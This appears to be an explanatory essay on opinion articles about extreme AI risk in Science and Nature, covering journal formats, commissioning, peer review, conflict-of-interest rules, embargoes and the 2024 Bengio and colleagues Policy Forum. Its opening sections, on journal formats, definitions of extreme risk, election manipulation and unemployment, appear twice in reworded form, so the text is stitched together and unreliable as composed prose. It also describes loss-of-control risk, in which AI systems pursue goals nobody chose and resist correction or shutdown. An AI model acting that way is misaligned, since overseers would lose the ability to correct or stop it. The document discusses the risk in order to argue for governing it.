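# Opinion Articles on Extreme AI Risk in Science and Nature

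## Opinion pages in Science and Nature, and the meaning of extreme AI risk

Science and Nature, the two best-known general-science journals, are weeklies that print news and opinion alongside research. Since 2023 researchers have used their opinion pages to warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could do very large or irreversible harm, to propose rules against it, and to dispute whether such warnings deserve priority over the harm AI already does. The most prominent warning is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, first posted it in October 2023 as a preprint (a manuscript made public before journal publication). Science published the final text, with 25 authors, on 20 May 2024. The University of Oxford (2024) announced it that day as a message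 to world leaders ahead of a summit on AI safety.

### What the two journals publish

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society founded in 1848, publishes Science. The journal first appeared in 1880 and has around 130,000 subscribers, with an estimated readership above 400,000 including people who read it through libraries. Nature first appeared in 1869 and belongs to Springer Nature, a German-British company formed by a merger in 2015. Both journals have very high impact factors, around 50, which measure how often researchers cite their recent articles.

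Most of the journals' standing comes from research papers, in which scientists report new results. Outside experts assess each manuscript before publication (peer review), and other laboratories can try to repeat the work. An opinion article usually has no new result. It draws on evidence that others have published and argues for what somebody ought to do about it, so a reader has to judge the argument itself. News and features are journalism, and freelancers write some of them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Nature Freelance Market Guide* (2022) lists per-word pay for news stories of up to 800 words and features of 2,500 to 3,000.

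The opinion formats that matter here are these:

- Policy Forum (Science): a short article on what scientific findings mean for policy.
- Perspective (Science): a short commentary in which scientists discuss recent developments in research. Nature uses the same name for a longer scholarly article, which the publisher's help page, *What submissions does Nature Portfolio Journals accept?*, groups with research Articles and Reviews.
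- Comment (Nature): an expert opinion article that calls for action; older guidelines call it Commentary.
- World View (Nature): a short personal column, usually by one author.
- Editorial: the journal's own view, unsigned, in Nature; a signed one-page opinion in Science.
- Letters and eLetters (Science), Correspondence (Nature): short replies from readers, with eLetters appearing online only.

According to an AAAS statement reproduced by the subscription agent ABE, all articles in Science, including editorials, are signed and give their authors' own views, not official positions of AAAS. The statement also commits the journal to publishing minority and conflicting opinions, so a warning in Science does not have the society's endorsement. Nature's editors, by contrast, speak for their journal in editorials such as *More-powerful AI is coming. Academia and industry must oversee it* (2024),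 which has no named author.

Sources outside the journals do not always keep these distinctions. AAAS's brochure for Science describes research articles as "peer-reviewed" and lists editorials, news and Perspectives separately. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where the co-author Yuval Noah Harari teaches, nevertheless lists the Policy Forum by Bengio and colleagues as a peer-reviewed article in its publications database. Opinion articles get different amounts of outside review depending on their format, and a database label is a poor guide to how much they received.

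Policy Forums also vary considerably in how much policy they contain. AAAS had told authors that "opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged", which permits advocacy without requiring it. Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts, in *Engaging policy in science writing*, read all 220 that Science published from 2011 to 2015 and checked whether each took a specific position, named who should act, and named the action. Slightly less than 27% did all three. Almost 33% took a position but left the actor or the action vague, and just over 40% proposed nothing specific. Bengio and colleagues would belong in the top group, since they tell large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Articles in the top group averaged over 100 citations, compared with over 250 for articles with no specific proposal, and Ruhl and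 colleagues were careful not to claim that any of them had influenced a government.

### What counts as extreme

Extreme AI risk is the possibility of very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI. It usually has three parts, which Bengio and colleagues name in their abstract.

In mass-casualty misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm that they lack the skill to do alone. For instance, a group might make a pandemic pathogen with a model's help. Loss of human control means that AI systems act on goals that nobody chose, or that somebody chose maliciously, and that people can no longer correct or stop them. Large-scale social harm can occur without mass-casualty misuse or loss of control, when companies' and governments' ordinary commercial and political uses of AI together lead to pervasive surveillance, deeper inequality or the collapse of any shared account of what is true. The most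 extreme outcome Bengio and colleagues describe is "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". The press service Scimex's summary of their article, *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, identifies loss of control as perhaps the biggest risk.

Some accounts of extreme AI risk leave out social harms. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reported on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose 40 scientists issued a preliminary report in July 2026. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or through malicious use", which covers only control and misuse. Popular usage is even looser. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who give odds of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation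 or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who quote the same percentage may therefore be forecasting different events. Axios adds that there is no scientific method for calculating the odds of extinction.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, makes a more careful attempt at a threshold for loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which sorts cases by severity and persistence. A "deviation" causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great difficulty, and a "strict" one cannot be contained. On this scale, extreme risk clearly includes strict loss of control and probably the worse bounded cases. The definition is hardest to apply to social harm, where no comparable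 scale has settled the boundary.

Election manipulation is a good test of what counts as extreme AI risk. Bengio and colleagues list customised mass manipulation among their societal-scale risks, and they put large-scale persuasion in the same list of dangerous capabilities as help with pandemic pathogens. A Policy Forum of January 2026 is devoted to the threat. According to the University of British Columbia's summary, *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026), swarms of AI personas could enter online communities, coordinate in real time across thousands of accounts and tilt elections. This would be a serious harm, but one manipulated vote is not very large compared with a pandemic, and it can be reversed. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign,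 and the country voted again the following May. Election manipulation is a grave but ordinary political crime unless the winners go on to disable the courts, the press and later elections. It then belongs under extreme risk, because nobody is left to undo the result.

Mass unemployment might count as an extreme risk because of its scale, but rarely because it is irreversible, since governments can in principle undo much of it through taxes, benefits, or limits on where firms deploy AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected expert judgements on 24 risks. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the panel had 272 specialists from 37 countries. Even assuming pragmatic mitigations, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment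 above 10%, as they did for weapons and cyberattacks. This gives some support for counting unemployment as extreme, but I would not rely on it heavily. The panel put all 24 risks above 5%, which suggests that the experts were either alarmed about all of them or interpreted "catastrophic" broadly.

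## Opinion pages in Science and Nature, and the meaning of extreme AI risk

Science and Nature, the two best-known general-science journals, are weeklies that print news and opinion alongside research. Since 2023 researchers have used their opinion pages to warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could do very large or irreversible harm, to propose rules against it, and to dispute whether such warnings deserve priority over the harm AI already does. The most prominent warning is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and their co-authors first posted it in October 2023 as a preprint (a manuscript made public before journal publication). Science published the final text, with 25 authors, on 20 May 2024. The University of Oxford (2024) announced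 it that day as a message to world leaders ahead of a summit on AI safety.

### What the two journals publish

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society founded in 1848, publishes Science. The journal first appeared in 1880 and has around 130,000 subscribers and an estimated readership of more than 400,000, including people who read it through libraries. Nature first appeared in 1869 and belongs to Springer Nature, a German-British company formed by a merger in 2015. Both journals have impact factors (a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent articles) of around 50, among the highest for general-science journals.

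Most of that standing comes from research papers, in which scientists report new results. Outside experts assess each manuscript before publication (peer review), and other laboratories can try to repeat the work. Opinion writers usually have no new result to report. They use evidence that others have published to argue for what somebody should do, so a reader has to judge the argument itself. News and features are journalism, and freelancers write some of them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Nature Freelance Market Guide* (2022) lists per-word pay for news stories of up to 800 words and features of 2,500 to 3,000.

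The opinion formats that matter here are these:

- Policy Forum (Science): a short article on what scientific findings mean for policy.
- Perspective (Science): a short commentary in which scientists discuss recent developments in research. Nature uses the same name for a longer scholarly article, which the publisher's help page, *What submissions does Nature Portfolio Journals accept?*, groups with research Articles and Reviews.
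- Comment (Nature): an expert opinion article that calls for action; older guidelines call it Commentary.
- World View (Nature): a short personal column, usually by one author.
- Editorial: the journal's own view, unsigned, in Nature; a signed one-page opinion in Science.
- Letters and eLetters (Science), Correspondence (Nature): short replies from readers, with eLetters appearing online only.

According to an AAAS statement reproduced by the subscription agent ABE, all articles in Science, including editorials, are signed and give their authors' own views rather than an official position of AAAS. AAAS also commits the journal to printing minority and conflicting opinions, so a warning in Science does not have the society's endorsement. Nature's editors, however, speak for their journal. *More-powerful AI is coming. Academia and industry must oversee it* (2024), published in Nature, has no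 named author and gives the journal's position.

AAAS's brochure for Science describes research articles as "peer-reviewed" and lists editorials, news and Perspectives separately. But the publications database of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where co-author Yuval Noah Harari teaches, lists the Policy Forum by Bengio and colleagues as a peer-reviewed article. Opinion articles get varying amounts of outside review, and a database label is a poor guide to how much.

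Policy Forums also vary widely in how specific their policy proposals are. Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts, in *Engaging policy in science writing*, read all 220 that Science published from 2011 to 2015 and checked whether each took a specific position, named who should act, and named the action. Slightly less than 27% did all three. Almost 33% took a position but left the actor or the action vague, and just over 40% proposed nothing specific. AAAS had told authors that "opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged", which permits advocacy without requiring it. Bengio and colleagues would meet all three criteria, since they tell large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Articles that met all three drew fewer citations on average (over 100, against over 250 for articles with no proposal), and Ruhl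 and colleagues did not claim that any of them had influenced a government.

### What counts as extreme

Extreme AI risk is the possibility of very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues name its three usual parts in their abstract.

In mass-casualty misuse, people who intend harm get some of the skill they need from an AI system. For instance, a group might use a model's help to make a pandemic pathogen that it could not otherwise make. Loss of human control means that AI systems act on goals that nobody chose, or that somebody chose maliciously, and that people can no longer correct or stop them. Large-scale social harm arises when companies and governments put AI to ordinary commercial and political use, and the combined effect is pervasive surveillance, deeper inequality or the collapse of any shared account of what is true. Bengio and colleagues give "the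 marginalization or extinction of humanity" as the most extreme outcome. Scimex's press summary, *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, singles out loss of control as perhaps the biggest risk.

Some descriptions of extreme AI risk leave out social harms. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* covered the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, 40 scientists who issued a preliminary report in July 2026. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or through malicious use, which includes only loss of control and misuse. Popular usage is looser still. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who give odds of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.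 Two people who quote the same percentage may therefore be forecasting different events. There is also no scientific method for working out the odds of extinction.

There has been a more careful attempt to set a threshold for loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, sorts cases by severity and persistence. A "deviation" causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and a "strict" one cannot be contained. On this scale, extreme risk plainly includes strict loss of control and probably the worse bounded cases. Social harm has no comparable scale, so the definition is hardest to apply there.

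Election manipulation is a good test of what counts as extreme risk. Bengio and colleagues list customised mass manipulation among their societal-scale risks, and they put large-scale persuasion in the same list of dangerous capabilities as help with pandemic pathogens. A Policy Forum of January 2026 describes how such manipulation might work. According to the University of British Columbia's summary, *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026), swarms of AI personas could enter online communities, coordinate in real time across thousands of accounts and tilt elections. This would be a serious harm, but one manipulated election is not very large beside a pandemic, and it can be reversed. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign, and the country voted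 again the following May. Election manipulation belongs under extreme risk if the winners go on to disable the courts, the press and later elections, because nobody is then left to undo the result.

Mass unemployment rarely qualifies as irreversible, since governments can in principle undo much of it through taxes, benefits or limits on where firms deploy AI, but it might qualify as extreme because of its scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) collected expert judgements on 24 risks. The experts were 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Even assuming pragmatic mitigations, they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment above 10%, as they did for weapons and cyberattacks. This is weak support for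 counting unemployment as extreme, because the panel put all 24 risks above 5%, which suggests that the experts either were alarmed about all of them or read "catastrophic" broadly.

Bengio and colleagues do not list unemployment as a harm. They treat cheap machine labour as a cause of harm, because once AI systems work faster and at lower cost than people, companies, governments and armies may have to hand decisions over to them or lose to rivals who do. Job losses across most of an economy would still fall within the definition, since they would be a very large harm even if a later government could reverse them, but a rise of a few points in the unemployment rate would not.

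The severity of a risk is also separate from the strength of the evidence for it. In a Policy Forum of July 2025, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues sort risks by how much is known about them. Scams, nonconsensual intimate imagery, bias and privacy violations already harm people. A second group, for which the evidence is partial, includes large-scale labour-market effects, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. This grouping doesn't show whether unemployment would be as bad as loss of control.

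### Nature before 2023

The dispute over priorities predates the current wave of warnings. In May 2015 Nature ran a Comment, *Robotics: Ethics of artificial intelligence*, to which four researchers each contributed a short piece. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He thought armies could field them within years rather than decades, and he expected small, cheap flying robots in such numbers that people would have no defence against them. He argued that AI and robotics researchers had to take a public position, as physicists had on nuclear weapons, because doing nothing amounted to a vote for continued development. The danger he described is mass-casualty misuse, which does not require a system to escape human control.

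In October 2016, Kate Crawford, a researcher then at Microsoft, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued instead that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already in use. Their article, *There is a blind spot in AI research*, was also a Comment. One example was software that judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. According to the news organisation ProPublica, it wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study how such systems affect communities at every stage, from design to use. Their argument holds only to the extent that concern about future harms draws attention away from present ones. Bengio and colleagues later argued that it need not, because present and future risks often share mechanisms and remedies.

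Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and five co-authors, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, published *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground* as a Comment in May 2021. They observed that AI research had concentrated on systems that act alone or win contests. They asked for work on machines that cooperate with each other and with people, and that help people cooperate among themselves. The Comment was more a research agenda than a warning. It matters to the later history partly because Hadfield, like Russell, went on to sign both of the 2024 articles in Science on advanced AI.

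### The articles from 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, Nature's editors argued against focusing on future AI catastrophe in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Science became the main venue for articles concerned with extreme future risks. In April 2024 it published *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, and in May the article by Bengio and colleagues. Both journals then covered biological weapons, Science in August with *AI and biosecurity: The need for governance*, by Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, and Nature in November with *AI could pose pandemic-scale biosecurity risks*, by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues.

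The articles of the last twelve months are more varied. Nature's *This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety* (2026) opens by noting that at least 30 AI-related laws were passed worldwide in 2023 and another 40 in 2024. Later in January, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues published the swarms article, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. In March, Science printed *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), by James Evans and colleagues, who reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself beyond human reach. They start from experiments in which reasoning models trained only for correct answers began to debate internally from different points of view. They infer that intelligence grows socially, and that the work ahead is to design institutions for mixed groups of people and AI agents. Petter Holme, a network scientist who admires Evans, replied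 on his blog in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) that "top scientific outlets like to push the AI industry's narrative". He considers collective superintelligence part of that narrative.

| Date | Journal and section | Authors | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Nature, Comment | Russell, one of four contributors | AI researchers must take a public position on lethal autonomous weapons |
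| October 2016 | Nature, Comment | Crawford and Calo | Fear of future AI distracts from the harms of systems in use |
| May 2021 | Nature, Comment | Dafoe and colleagues | AI research should aim at cooperation between machines and people |
| June 2023 | Nature, editorial | Unsigned | Doomsday talk draws attention away from present risks |
| April 2024 | Science, Policy Forum | Cohen and colleagues | Governments should stop developers building long-term planning agents too capable to test safely |
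| May 2024 | Science, Policy Forum | Bengio and colleagues | Society is unprepared; safety research must grow and rules must tighten as capabilities do |
| August 2024 | Science, Policy Forum | Bloomfield and colleagues | Governments should evaluate advanced biological AI models and impose safeguards if needed |
| November 2024 | Nature, Comment | Pannu and colleagues | Safety tests should focus on capabilities that could help cause a pandemic |
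| December 2024 | Nature, editorial | Unsigned | Academic and industry scientists should oversee more powerful AI together |
| July 2025 | Science, Policy Forum | Bommasani and colleagues | AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and help to produce it |
| January 2026 | Nature, one-page article | Nature | Countries should come together on AI safety this year |
| January 2026 | Science, Policy Forum | Schroeder and colleagues | Swarms of AI personas threaten democratic debate and elections |
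| March 2026 | Science, essay | Evans and colleagues | Growth in intelligence will be social, and institutions must govern it |

In late September 2026 the University of Cambridge, rather than either journal, published one of the most striking recent warnings, an article on the automation of AI research. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają* that the signatories included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all in a personal capacity. They wrote that loss of control could, in the extreme case, lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, almost the same words that Bengio and colleagues had used in Science. Speed may be one reason to publish outside the journals, since the Science article took seven months to go from preprint to publication.

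## How opinion articles are commissioned, reviewed and edited

Authors can write a Policy Forum and then submit it to Science. At Nature, an editor has traditionally chosen the subject of a Comment and asked someone to write it. Because of this difference, the journals have different rules about drafts and publicity. Readers cannot assume that outside experts checked an article of either type.

### Who proposes and who decides

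Science's older author instructions listed the Policy Forum among the kinds of manuscript that researchers could submit, and this still seems to be the case. *Science Formatting Requirements*, a guide from Manusights, a company that sells checks on draft manuscripts, describes Perspectives as mostly invited but does not describe Policy Forums that way. Some authors will have talked to an editor before submitting, and according to the guide, their cover letter to Science should mention any such discussions.

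Bengio and colleagues very probably wrote their May 2024 Science article on their own initiative. According to Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now*, the preprint came out with a policy supplement in October 2023, in the run-up to Britain's AI safety summit. An editor at Science might have seen that version and invited them to submit it.

Nature's rules were much stricter in 2009. According to *Other submitted material*, an archived Nature page from that year, the Commentary Editor commissioned all Commentaries, and the journal did not consider unsolicited ones. Nature wanted Commentaries to be agenda-setting and "often provocative". Outsiders could still propose a News and Views article (a short explanation of a new research result) by email, or ask about an Essay by sending a one-paragraph synopsis.

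Nature now calls the section Comment, but its commissioning rule may not have changed much. According to the publisher's current help page, *What submissions does Nature Portfolio Journals accept?*, the online system accepts Articles, Reviews, Perspectives and Matters Arising (formal challenges to published research), and many Nature sections take no unsolicited contributions. Comments are not among the accepted types, but the page does not name the sections closed to unsolicited work, so it is unclear whether a Comment editor would read a proposal from a stranger. Even under the 2009 rule, a researcher who knew an editor could suggest a subject, which the editor could then commission.

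Commissioning makes it easier for a journal to print several views of a question. An editor appears to have assembled Nature's four-part Comment of May 2015, for example. Open submission depends more on who happens to write in. It is better for researchers whose concerns editors have not yet noticed, but it also favours organised groups, which can submit a finished text with a long list of well-known signatories.

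### Length, references and form

Manusights gives the limits for a Policy Forum as 2,000 to 3,000 words, up to 15 references and one or two figures. These numbers are second-hand. The company states that it checked them against Science's author page in October 2026, and they are at least consistent with the printed articles. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), fills three pages, and the May 2024 article fills four. The company's figures for other formats in Science show how little room a Policy Forum has for evidence:

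| Format in Science | Main text | References | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Article | 3,000 words (up to 6,000 in an extended online format) | About 50 (up to 100) | Original research |
| Review | Up to 5,000 words | Up to 150 | Survey of published research |
| Policy Article | 2,000 to 3,000 words | Up to 15 | New, unpublished data with policy implications |
| Policy Forum | 2,000 to 3,000 words | Up to 15 | Argument from work already published |
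| Perspective | About 1,000 or 1,800 words | Up to 15 | Comment on recent research |

A Research Article of 3,000 words can have 50 references, while a Policy Forum of the same length can have 15. The May 2024 article has 25 authors, so under this limit it has more authors than references. A Policy Forum also has to use some of its 15 references for law. Ruhl and colleagues found that in the Policy Forums with the most specific proposals, over a third of references were to laws, official reports and other policy sources. At the current limit, that would leave about ten references for the science.

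Most factual sentences in a Policy Forum therefore have no citation or share one with other claims. The limit on references also restricts what reviewers can achieve. If a reviewer asks for a source for a claim, authors who have already used all 15 references must drop one or cut the claim.

A Research Article opens with an abstract of up to 125 words on the purpose and findings of the work. A Policy Forum instead has a single sentence under its title. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, for example, has the words "Policy Forum" above its title and one sentence about evidence below it. University databases copy this sentence into the abstract field. Oxford's repository entry for the May 2024 article therefore has a line about technical research and "adaptive, proactive governance", with no mention of human extinction. The preprint had a full abstract that set out the risks.

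### Financial interests

Science and Nature both tightened their rules on authors' financial interests in 2003, after complaints about articles that reported no experiments. The Associated Press story *2 Journals to Review Editorial Policies* (Verrengia, 2003) reported that both journals had published material by researchers with undisclosed financial interests in their fields. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, had written to both journals, and editors at both replied that none of the examples involved experimental results.

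That reply is less reassuring than the editors probably intended. Readers can compare a research paper's conclusion with its data, but much of an opinion article depends on its authors' judgement, so an undisclosed payment matters at least as much there. The journals did act on the complaints. According to The Scientist's *Journals 'Fess Up to Authors' Financial Conflicts*, Nature's new policy was to take effect that October. Science began requiring all authors to disclose every source of funding for their research in a brief, printable statement. Its executive editor, Monica Bradford, said that it might also start publishing authors' declarations of financial interests. According to Manusights, the current rules require every author to fill out a conflict-of-interest form, and competing interests are listed in the acknowledgments.

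Such forms are useful in the AI debate because someone who owns shares in a large AI company might gain from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. They are much worse at revealing intellectual commitments. Researchers who have spent ten years warning about loss of control, or calling such warnings a distraction, have reputations at stake but nothing to declare on the form.

### Preprints, embargoes and press releases

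Science gives authors more freedom than Nature to post a draft before publication. According to Sherpa Romeo's *Default Policy*, an entry in a database of publishers' archiving rules, authors may put the version they submitted to Science on a preprint server, but the journal may treat this as prior publication, so they should ask the editor. In *Demystifying the editorial process*, an interview with Nature Portfolio editors, one editor says that authors cannot put invited, commissioned content on a preprint server before it is published, and must wait six months before posting it in a repository. Under that rule, Bengio and colleagues could not have posted a commissioned Comment as a preprint in October 2023 and then published it in Nature the following May.

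Once a manuscript is under consideration at Science, its authors should not post versions revised in response to editors or reviewers, or give it to the press. Journalists usually see an article shortly before publication under an embargo, an agreement not to report on it until a set time. In *Journals and the Media*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) acknowledges the criticism that embargoes serve journals' own interests and slow the spread of scientific information. It believes the benefits outweigh the harms, partly because embargoes allow the orderly release of medical findings, some of which could move financial markets.

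Those reasons hardly apply to an argument that anyone could have read in an earlier version seven months before. For the May 2024 article, a fixed release time was mainly useful for coordination. Science put the article online one day before the AI summit in Seoul opened and four days before the date of the printed issue. Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre with five of the 25 authors, noted in its announcement, *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024), that the release coincided with the summit. The journal decides when an article goes online, so the authors could not have arranged this alone. The timing was not necessarily improper, but it was an editorial choice that helped the authors' campaign.

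Some of the publicity used quotations that predated the article. In the University of Oxford's May 2024 press release, Stuart Russell said that advanced AI systems "are not toys" and that it was "utterly reckless" to increase their capabilities before understanding how to make them safe. Common Dreams had printed the same words in October 2023.

AAAS wrote its own press release, which Scimex reproduced, and mistakenly changed the authors' target from a third of AI research budgets to "at least one-third of their budgets". For a company like Google, a third of the whole budget is far more than a third of AI research spending. Journalists on a deadline often work from the release, and reviewing the article would not have caught an error introduced afterwards.

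Publication in a journal also gives authors access to EurekAlert!, a service run by AAAS through which universities and journals send news releases to reporters. EurekAlert!'s *Content Eligibility Guidelines* exclude preprints and accept commentary only if a peer-reviewed journal has published it. The commentary itself need not have been peer reviewed, so a 3,000-word argument about AI can become eligible on the day Science prints it, even if no outside expert has read it.

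### What "peer reviewed" means for these articles

An article in a peer-reviewed journal has not necessarily been peer reviewed itself, though people easily assume it has. In 2009 Science's *Information for Authors* described the journal as "a weekly, peer-reviewed journal" that publishes original research along with analyses of science policy. Its research papers were peer reviewed, but the description did not mean that outside experts had assessed any particular policy analysis.

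*Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance*, a document from Nature's publisher that applies to Springer and Discover journals but not to Nature itself, describes peer review of an article as usually involving at least two independent experts. By this standard, neither an editor's careful reading nor fact-checking by the journal's staff counts as peer review.

Outsiders review Science's Policy Forums "in many cases", according to Ruhl and colleagues, but not in all. The journal's older instructions left peer review of commentary to the editors' discretion. According to Nature's 2009 page, Reviews, Progress articles, Analyses and Hypotheses were peer reviewed. Readers' letters usually were not, although editors sought informal advice on them when necessary. The page did not mention review in its entry for Commentary, and because it did so for other types of article, Commentaries probably were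 not routinely reviewed.

This makes the labels on the two 2024 articles in Science hard to interpret. The Hebrew University's database labels both the April article by Cohen and colleagues and the one by Bengio and colleagues as peer-reviewed. It also marks the April article as externally published, meaning the university's researcher wrote it while working elsewhere. Both entries include citation counts from the commercial index Scopus, so the university quite possibly imported the records without asking anyone about the review.

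Oxford's repository looks like better evidence, because several of the authors worked at Oxford and the repository holds the accepted manuscript. Its entry for Bengio and colleagues gives the peer review status as "Peer reviewed". But it also gives the acceptance date as 9 September 2023, and the authors did not release even the first version until October. If the date were right, Science would have held an accepted article on an urgent subject for more than eight months, through one AI summit and almost until the next. The date is probably wrong, which makes the peer review status less trustworthy too.

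The category of a press release on EurekAlert! could show whether a commentary was peer-reviewed. EurekAlert! (2021) split its category for research news in two because reporters wanted an easier way to tell which news came from peer-reviewed work. A release about a commentary belongs under "Peer-Reviewed Publications" only if the commentary itself was reviewed, and otherwise under "Reports and Proceedings". EurekAlert! does not check the science in the releases and holds the submitting organisation responsible for accuracy, but when AAAS submits a release about its own journal, the press office can ask the editor. The category on such a release should therefore be more reliable than a university's database. The text of AAAS's release on the May 2024 article calls it a Policy Forum but does not mention who proposed it or whether anyone outside the journal reviewed it. Scimex lists the same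 article as "Research: Paper".

Both 2024 articles probably had some outside review (perhaps a 75% chance), since many Policy Forums do and two universities recorded the May article as peer reviewed. Even if both were reviewed, the label "peer reviewed" does not show how many people read the manuscripts or what the editors asked them to check. A reviewer may recommend an opinion article because it is clear, timely and fair to opponents while disagreeing with its main proposal. Peer review would therefore not mean that independent experts had confirmed the danger of losing control of AI, or had agreed that governments should spend a particular share of their research money on safety.

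### Whether light review is good enough

The first argument for light review is speed. Governments write AI rules on their own timetable, and advice that arrives after a summit or a vote is much less useful. The AI systems an article describes may also be out of date by the time it appears. This argument is good in general, but it applies poorly to the May 2024 article, whose authors had already made their advice public without the journal.

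A better argument is that opinion articles need room for judgement. Reviewers of a research paper ask whether the conclusions follow from the methods, but no experiment shows that a third of a research budget is the right amount to spend on safety. Two competent reviewers could disagree about that indefinitely. If editors treated disagreement as a reason for rejection, they would mostly print uncontroversial proposals. Warnings about rare disasters would be rejected especially often, because they can't cite examples.

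Reviewers can check some of the claims in an opinion article. According to AAAS's release, Bengio and colleagues argue that very few resources go into safety compared with making AI more powerful. A reviewer can test that against published papers or company spending. Their view that humanity is not on track to handle the risks is a judgement, and a reviewer can reasonably ask only that they explain it. Their spending target is a recommendation, which they should be free to make. Reviewing only the factual premises would not restrict the authors' freedom, and it should be quick for an article with 15 references.

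AAAS tells Policy Forum authors to acknowledge other views, and a good editor will enforce that. But an editor who handles articles on vaccines one week and fisheries the next may not know which objection is missing from an article on AI, while a specialist who disagrees with the article will notice at once. This seems the strongest reason to use outside reviewers for contested subjects, provided that the editor can overrule a reviewer who simply dislikes the conclusion.

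Readers of the printed journal know what a Policy Forum is, but few people outside universities see the article there. Most find it through a press release or a database, and by then it has been described as a "major paper", a piece of research or, in Russell's words, "a consensus paper". AAAS's release on the same day referred to a lack of consensus about how to manage the risks. Replies from other researchers can correct a mistake in the article, but they are shorter and usually appear after the news coverage.

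The journal's reputation also protects authors in a way it does not protect readers. Ruhl and colleagues recommend the Policy Forum as a place where scientists can move into policy "without fear of being labeled as compromising their scientific standards". They expected that editing, together with review in many cases, would lead to articles that use reliable science, but they did not test this, and they assumed for their study that scientists use science responsibly. If only some articles get outside review, all of them still get the same protection from the journal's name. Science and Nature could fix most of this by ending each opinion article with a line stating whether outside experts reviewed it and, if so, whether they checked the facts, the argument or both.

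## The 2024 Science article on managing extreme AI risks

The May 2024 article is a warning, a research agenda and a plan for regulation in one. The copy that Bengio and colleagues posted with the supplementary references included lists 95 sources, over six times the usual limit for a Policy Forum. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI systems may outperform people across many critical domains within this decade or the next.
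2. AI systems that act on their own may pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. People may then be unable to keep those systems in check.
4. Safety research and government rules are far behind the technology.
5. Governments and companies should therefore prepare before anyone can prove that the danger is real.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about what is possible. The authors agree that these steps are uncertain, so a critic gains little by pointing this out. The critic has to show that a step is extremely improbable, or that the downsides of preparing outweigh the benefits.

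### Whether AI could overtake people by 2040

Bengio and colleagues base their forecast mostly on the inputs to AI systems. They estimate that investment in training the most advanced models triples every year, while AI chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Because these gains multiply, effective computing power for training would grow about 10.5 times in a year and about a hundredfold in two.

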